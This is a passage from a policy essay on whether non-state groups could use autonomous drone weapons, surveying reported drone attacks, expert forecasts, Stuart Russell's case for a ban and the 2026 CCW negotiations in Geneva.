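Scharre and Russell disagree much less about home-made weapons. Mind Matters quotes Scharre as writing that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons is "already too ubiquitous to stop", and he compared the problem to terrorists driving cars into crowds. Russell's case in Breaking Defense also concedes that no spy agency could find everyone who makes small numbers of drones. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell's November 2026 warning about open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, concerned biological weapons.

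As of December 2026, no non-state group is confirmed to have attacked with a drone that selected its own target. Such an attack might be hard to recognise, because investigators usually need the wreckage to tell how a drone found its target, as they did at Zaporizhzhia.

In the best-known launch without pilots, an unidentified Syrian rebel group sent 13 home-made drones against Russian bases at Khmeimim and Tartus in January 2018. Ware reports that satellite navigation guided them to a predetermined target. Since people had chosen the target, the drones were not autonomous weapons. Ware calls them a swarm, but does not describe the communication between drones that a swarm in the strict sense requires.

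The Syrian attack also exposes a gap in Russell's argument that a very large attack requires autonomy because there are too few pilots. A drone sent to a fixed point needs no pilot, which is why Russia can launch Shaheds by the thousand. An attacker needs a machine that chooses its own targets mainly to hunt people, because they move. A group could therefore attack buildings on a large scale without the weapon Russell wanted to ban, but would need it for the selective killing shown in the film.

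Two drone attacks had much larger effects, but they are poor evidence of what a non-state group can do with drones alone. In September 2019, drones struck oil installations at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia, and the country suspended over half its daily oil output. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, claimed responsibility, but Kallenborn and colleagues note that later evidence pointed to Iran itself. On 7 October 2023, Hamas opened its attack on Israel with small commercial drones carrying explosives, which were important to the attack but supported a ground assault. According to *On the Horizon*, they knocked out observation towers, cameras and communications along the Gaza border, which helped Hamas fighters break through.

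Jihadist groups in West Africa have also used drones in recent attacks. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) recounts how armed drones played a key role when Islamic State West Africa Province launched four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in late October 2025. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) describes an ambush in Mali that the al-Qaeda-linked group JNIM said it carried out on a convoy of Malian and Russian troops. Drones struck first, and fighters on the ground followed.

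*African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Malian separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate filmed attacks with first-person-view drones during a joint assault on the army and its Russian allies. The videos look much like those from Ukraine, 5,000 kilometres away. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (1 December 2026) reported that an armed group in Nigeria was making its own drones to use against the military.

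Other reports do not clearly identify the attacker. Xinhua's *Drone attacks kill 35 govt soldiers in E. Yemen* (2026) quotes an unnamed military official who believed that some of the strikes also involved ballistic missiles. Nasruminallah (2026), in *Drone attacks target Bannu peace jirga*, reports successive quadcopter strikes on a tribal gathering in north-western Pakistan. In the table, a dash marks missing information.

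| Attack | Drones | Deaths | Control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Iraq, 2016 (Islamic State) | – | 2 | – | Ware |
| Mosul, 2016 (Islamic State) | 12 overhead at one point | – | Probably pilots | Kallenborn and colleagues |
| Syria, January 2018 (unidentified rebels) | 13 | None reported | Preset target | Ware |
| Venezuela, August 2018 (attempt on President Maduro) | 2 | None reported | – | Breaking Defense |
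| Eastern Yemen, August 2026 (attacker unclear) | – | At least 35, some perhaps from missiles | – | Xinhua |
| Near Niono, Mali, September 2026 (JNIM) | – | At least 4 Russians in the whole ambush | – | Noude |
| Malian airfield, 2026 (separatists or al-Qaeda affiliate) | – | Three men hit, deaths unclear | Pilots | Corey-Boulet and colleagues |
| Bannu, Pakistan, November 2026 (attacker unclear) | More than one | None reported, 10 injured | – | Nasruminallah |

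The table has too many gaps to show whether attacks have grown since 2018. Even the highest death toll, in Yemen, is a tiny fraction of the thousands who die in the film, and it may not be the work of a non-state group or of drones alone. Most of the victims were soldiers in war zones. The gathering at Bannu is the clearest exception and the closest to the kind of target Russell had in mind.

### What specialists expect

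Scharre forecast in February 2018 that attacks would become larger, more frequent and more autonomous, but would still fall short of mass destruction. He also expected the drones to cooperate eventually. He made the forecast soon after the attack in Syria and another that used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker.

Nearly nine years later, Scharre has been right about the frequency of attacks. In Africa the change has been so large that *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage. Scharre's upper limit has also held. No confirmed attack has shown the growth in autonomy and cooperation that he expected, though he set no date for it.

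*On the Horizon* explains the uneven progress as a pattern of long stable periods broken by short bursts of innovation in terrorist drone use. Islamic State's success in arming commercial drones set off one burst in the mid-2010s, and from 2018 to 2024 most groups other than the Houthis copied its methods without adding much. The article forecasts another burst as groups learn from Ukraine. The videos from Mali, which appeared the following year, fit that forecast well for fast piloted drones. The article also predicts that AI-assisted targeting will make attacks more precise, but there is still no evidence of this.

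*A Plague of Locusts* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022), the academic study behind *Swarming Terror*, is more cautious about who would attempt a large attack. Kallenborn and his colleagues weighed the chance of mass casualties, precision and publicity against a steep learning curve and the risk of failure. They judged jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants the most likely to use several drones at once, because Islamic State, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis already had experience with single ones. They were right about jihadists, but much of the recent activity has been in West Africa.

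In the shorter article they also asked why a terrorist would use drones that carry a few pounds each when a truck bomb can do far more damage. That is a good question about attacks on crowds, but it applies less to attacks on chosen individuals, because a truck bomb would also kill everyone nearby. Kallenborn and colleagues themselves imagined drones with face recognition killing only a terrorist's political opponents, and called this "mass discriminatory terrorism".

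Ware argued that terrorists could realistically acquire autonomous weapons by developing them, buying them or benefiting from leaks. In the article's conclusion, Ware rated the likelihood of a killer-robot attack as low, then called the threat "imminent" in the next sentence. The first judgement has been more accurate in the seven years since.

Some newer work is sceptical. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute 25 years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, criticise the assumption that a new technology must transform terrorism because it makes new tactics possible. Byman and Subrahmanian explain that it often does not, because terrorist groups tend to stay with what works. They are short of money and skilled people, and a failed experiment can expose the whole network. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman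 and Subrahmanian expect AI to bring small, cumulative changes rather than "autonomous superweapons".

Their reasoning is a better argument that terrorists will adopt autonomous weapons late than that they never will. According to CSIS, terrorists usually adopt technologies that are already on sale or that states have shown to work. First-person-view drones spread this way from Ukraine to Mali, and autonomous targeting may follow once armies have made it cheap and reliable. Some groups are also less wary of new software than the general pattern suggests. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. However, using AI to help run a group's operations is very different from letting a drone decide whom to kill.

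Byman and Subrahmanian add that even very violent groups have supporters they do not want to kill, which helps explain why most have shown little interest in biological weapons. This restraint would be weaker with the drones Russell feared, because a group could program them to spare its own side.

For now, attackers outside war zones operate on a much smaller scale. Dass, in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that lone attackers and small cells are increasingly trying to use commercial drones, which carry little but can still cause panic. If any of them add autonomous targeting, they will probably attack with only a few drones. That would require neither a leak from an army nor an organisation able to hide thousands of weapons.

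## Would a ban keep them out of terrorists' hands?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind governments, and terrorists would ignore it, but Russell expects it to make the weapons harder for them to get. Governments that joined would stop their armies and companies from mass-producing the weapons, so terrorists would find no large stocks to buy or steal. The treaty would do little to stop a group from adapting a few civilian drones, because those don't come from arms factories.

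Russell's model for a ban is the Chemical Weapons Convention. He told Crowder that chemical weapons are "extremely low-tech" and anyone can find out how to make them, but nobody mass-produces them because of the treaty. When Syria made small amounts and used them, he said, other countries responded extremely harshly. Syria's case supports his point that the treaty prevents mass production, but it also shows that a government can still make enough to kill people.

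Russell gave the chemical industry much of the credit. If a customer orders 500 tons of a chemical that could go into a weapon, the company has to find out who the customer is before shipping it. He wanted similar rules requiring drone makers to check their customers' identities and report orders above a certain size. He also favoured software that keeps a drone inside the country where its owner bought it, and a kill switch that deactivates it. The US aviation regulator was then considering kill switches for all drones above a certain size. Russell admitted that people can defeat any computer security measure, but he thought these would still be useful. In 2019 he told Breaking Defense that inspectors could detect secret mass production, perhaps on the model of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which monitors compliance with the chemical treaty.

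Some of these measures would do little to prevent terrorism. Russell wanted the geographic limit mainly to keep people from starting wars with drones, and it would not hinder an attacker who bought them in their own country. A group skilled enough to install targeting software could probably remove a kill switch. Customer checks and order reports are more promising, because they apply before a group has any drones.

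### Chemical weapons and drones compared

This kind of control can work even when there is a civilian market, since ordinary industry also uses many of the chemicals that go into weapons. But large orders for drones are less suspicious than large orders for those chemicals. Russell says that by 2022 companies were routinely putting on aerobatic displays with more than 3,000 quadcopters. A reporting threshold low enough to catch a terrorist group would also flag every such display.

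Software is even harder to control than chemicals, because anyone can copy a program without ordering it from a supplier who could track the quantity sold. Russell says existing technologies, such as the vision systems of self-driving cars, are enough to build the weapon. The more this is true, the less a treaty can control, because governments are not going to restrict software that detects pedestrians.

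Inspectors would also have trouble telling legal drones from illegal ones. A nerve agent is illegal wherever they find it, but an armed drone with a human pilot would remain legal under the ban, and new software might turn it into an illegal weapon without changing its appearance. The Kargu, the Turkish drone that Russell cited in his Reith Lecture, already looks the same in piloted and autonomous modes. Terrorists who stole a large stock of legal piloted drones might be able to convert them in the same way.

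The comparison works better for the palm-sized drone in *Slaughterbots*. A tiny drone with a built-in explosive charge has no civilian use, and inspectors could recognise a factory that made hundreds of thousands of them. The treaty would therefore have its best chance against the weapon Russell feared most, and much less chance against converted versions of the larger drones that armies already buy by the million.

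Russell also cited the treaty on biological weapons, though less consistently. In 2017 he told Crowder that its big weakness was that it had no verification and didn't require industry to cooperate. In his 2022 memoir, he called the bans on chemical and biological weapons "quite effective" and attributed this partly to their moral simplicity. If the biological ban has worked without industry controls, those controls may matter less than he suggested in 2017. Or governments may have had other reasons for leaving biological weapons alone, in which case the treaty would be a poor guide to a ban on drones.

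### Objections to a ban

Scharre's main objection was that a ban could not stop terrorists from building crude autonomous weapons out of hobby drones. Russell largely agreed, and defended the treaty only as a way to prevent mass production. They disagree about whether weapons produced for militaries would ever reach terrorists, and so about whether preventing that production would protect anyone from terrorism.

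Scharre also argued that a ban might not cover the weapons in the film, because they discriminate between targets. The laws of war forbid weapons that are by nature indiscriminate, and governments created the CCW to restrict weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering. The film's drones kill only the people their owners target, so a treaty against weapons that cannot tell civilians from soldiers might well not cover them. But when the Institute released the sequel, it demanded a ban on weapons that select and attack people on their own, which would cover the drones. Scharre's objection therefore applies more to some ways of drafting a ban than to a ban as such. Russell similarly complains in his memoir that both sides have paid too much attention to accuracy.

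Sam Wallace, an early critic, called the 2015 proposal unrealistic and dangerous, and Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied. A ban could be dangerous if law-abiding countries gave up the weapons while everyone else kept them. Russell told Crowder that it made no sense to think a treaty would leave the weapons with "the bad guys and not the good guys", and again pointed to the chemical treaty. His ban would also leave countries with defences, because he excluded machines that fire only at missiles. The same reasoning would exempt drones that attack only other drones.

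According to Russell, Russian diplomats said they worried that a treaty would interfere with peaceful uses of AI. He called this "kind of nonsense", since the biological weapons treaty has not stopped biologists from doing useful research. That is a good answer for the ban itself, but it is less convincing for the industry controls he proposed, because customer checks, flight limits and kill switches would all affect makers and buyers of civilian drones.

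The Economist doubted that arms control could hold back a technology that works. The war in Ukraine has made this objection harder to answer than it was in 2017. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to let a drone finish its attack without an operator. A treaty would require them to give up something that already helps them in battle, and Russell's argument about terrorists has to outweigh that advantage.

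### The appeal to self-interest

Russell thinks a ban can keep autonomous weapons out of terrorists' hands, because the United States has accepted such an argument before. As he recounts in his memoir, a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread weapons of mass extermination. Richard Nixon became convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less secure, and renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Britain helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention.

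Great powers can have a selfish reason to support a ban. Expensive weapons favor rich countries because few others can afford them. But if a weapon is cheap and needs few people, small states and terrorist groups can threaten a great power they couldn't reach before. The great power would then be safer if nobody had the weapon, even if it could build the best version. Russell hoped the American and British governments would eventually see small autonomous drones this way.

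They had not done so by 2022. Russell suspected that both governments mainly wanted to stay ahead of enemies who might develop AI weapons. Their delegations in Geneva also argued that automated targeting could protect civilians by making attacks more precise. Russell replied that this assumes people will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones today. If other groups used them more often and against other targets, far more civilians could die.

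Nixon's decision is a fair precedent for a great power renouncing a weapon because it is cheap. But American forces did not rely on biological weapons in battle, while armies now use drones every day and are adding autonomy to them. Nixon could also act alone. If the United States renounced small autonomous weapons today, Russian and Ukrainian factories could still produce them, and terrorists might get them from those factories.

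### A ban on small weapons only

In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They included AI researchers and specialists in military affairs, arms control and diplomacy. According to Russell, the discussion seemed to be making no progress until the group considered a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload for autonomous weapons. This would rule out small ones designed to kill people.

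The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had invented a musket ball designed to explode inside its victim, and Russia's diplomats feared that such an inhumane weapon could start an arms race. They called a meeting, where the participants agreed to ban exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell writes that the ban still holds, at least approximately.

A similar limit for autonomous weapons would let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell suggested something close to this in 2017, when he told Crowder that a treaty might ban antipersonnel weapons but allow autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat. Large machines are much less suited to the kind of attack he feared, because a million of them would not fit in a shipping container. Inspectors could also weigh a drone and its charge, which is easier than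 working out what its software can do.

Much would depend on where governments set the limit. If they copied the figure from 1868 and required a payload of at least 400 grams, the Kargu would remain legal, since it carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive. That limit would ban the smaller drones that could make an attack by a million of them possible, but allow a larger one that armies already have and terrorists might steal.

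Russell thought such an agreement would be better than nothing but far from ideal. In practice it would accept that machines may decide whom to kill, whereas a total ban would preserve the moral stigma against this. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would constantly push against the limit, and Russell thought a black market was likely. He preferred simple prohibitions like the chemical treaty, which forbids armies to use irritant chemicals that police in many countries may use.

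The likelihood of a black market matters most for terrorism. Under a limited ban, companies would keep making and improving autonomous weapons just above the limit, and the knowledge and components would be useful for making smaller ones. A total ban would be stronger if the countries that make the weapons joined it. The limited ban was a compromise that gave those countries a reason to join.

### Where negotiations stand

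Governments have come closer to agreeing on how to define the weapons than on whether to restrict them. In 2023, CCW members asked their expert group to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, as chair, drafted a text and kept revising it. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

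The UN and the Red Cross warned about the weapons in August. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of the year. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The resolution sent the matter back to the CCW in Geneva, where any of the five that belong to the convention could block it.

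The CCW held its review conference there from 16 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the draft changed through the last night. The account is detailed, though it comes from the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Early in the week most states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both. The final text asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

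ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that this work is to continue until 2028. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) says the agreement leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, which called the agreement "a significant step forward". Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to a fourteenth year of talks, though "Slaughterbots are already here". Weapons that choose their own targets do already exist, but no confirmed attack has used palm-sized drones to hunt particular people, as in the film.

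Russia was the most determined opponent of binding rules, but the United States also resisted them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting, says the United States largely prefers to let each country impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), also based on Guardian reporting, says diplomats credited the American delegates with seeking a consensus while Russia stalled. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text.

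China was not among the five opponents in October, and Bot Mutiny lists it with the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol in Geneva. The push for a binding treaty came mainly from Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. Turkey, where a state-owned company makes the Kargu, preferred a non-binding agreement.

Many more states now support binding rules. Wareham's report listed 22 states in favour of a ban in November 2017, and Russell put the number at 30 in 2022. Halfway through the 2026 conference, 98 backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The last figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because a binding instrument could restrict the weapons without banning them. The number of supporters also matters less for keeping the weapons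 from terrorists than whether the main producers are among them.

The new mandate does not settle whether an agreement would deal with non-state actors. Løvold's account of the drafts mentions no provision on them, and neither Reuters nor ABC News reports one. A treaty could still affect terrorists without naming them, since Russell's argument relies on governments controlling production. But customer checks, order reports and inspections would need their own provisions, and a voluntary agreement could not oblige any government to adopt them.

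Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Russell had expected this in 2022. He pointed out that the General Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after it failed in a body that required consensus, and that campaigners and governments had agreed on the landmine ban outside the UN. Such a process would avoid a Russian veto, but it could not make Russia or the United States sign, and neither has joined the landmine treaty.

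In December 2017 Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were "less than 50/50", and named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct one. A year before that period ends, there is no ban, and the CCW's new timetable runs past it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Even at that pace, talks that began after the November conference would finish in early 2028. Countries have also not agreed on anything weaker, such as the informal moratorium that Russell thought they might accept to gain time for a treaty.
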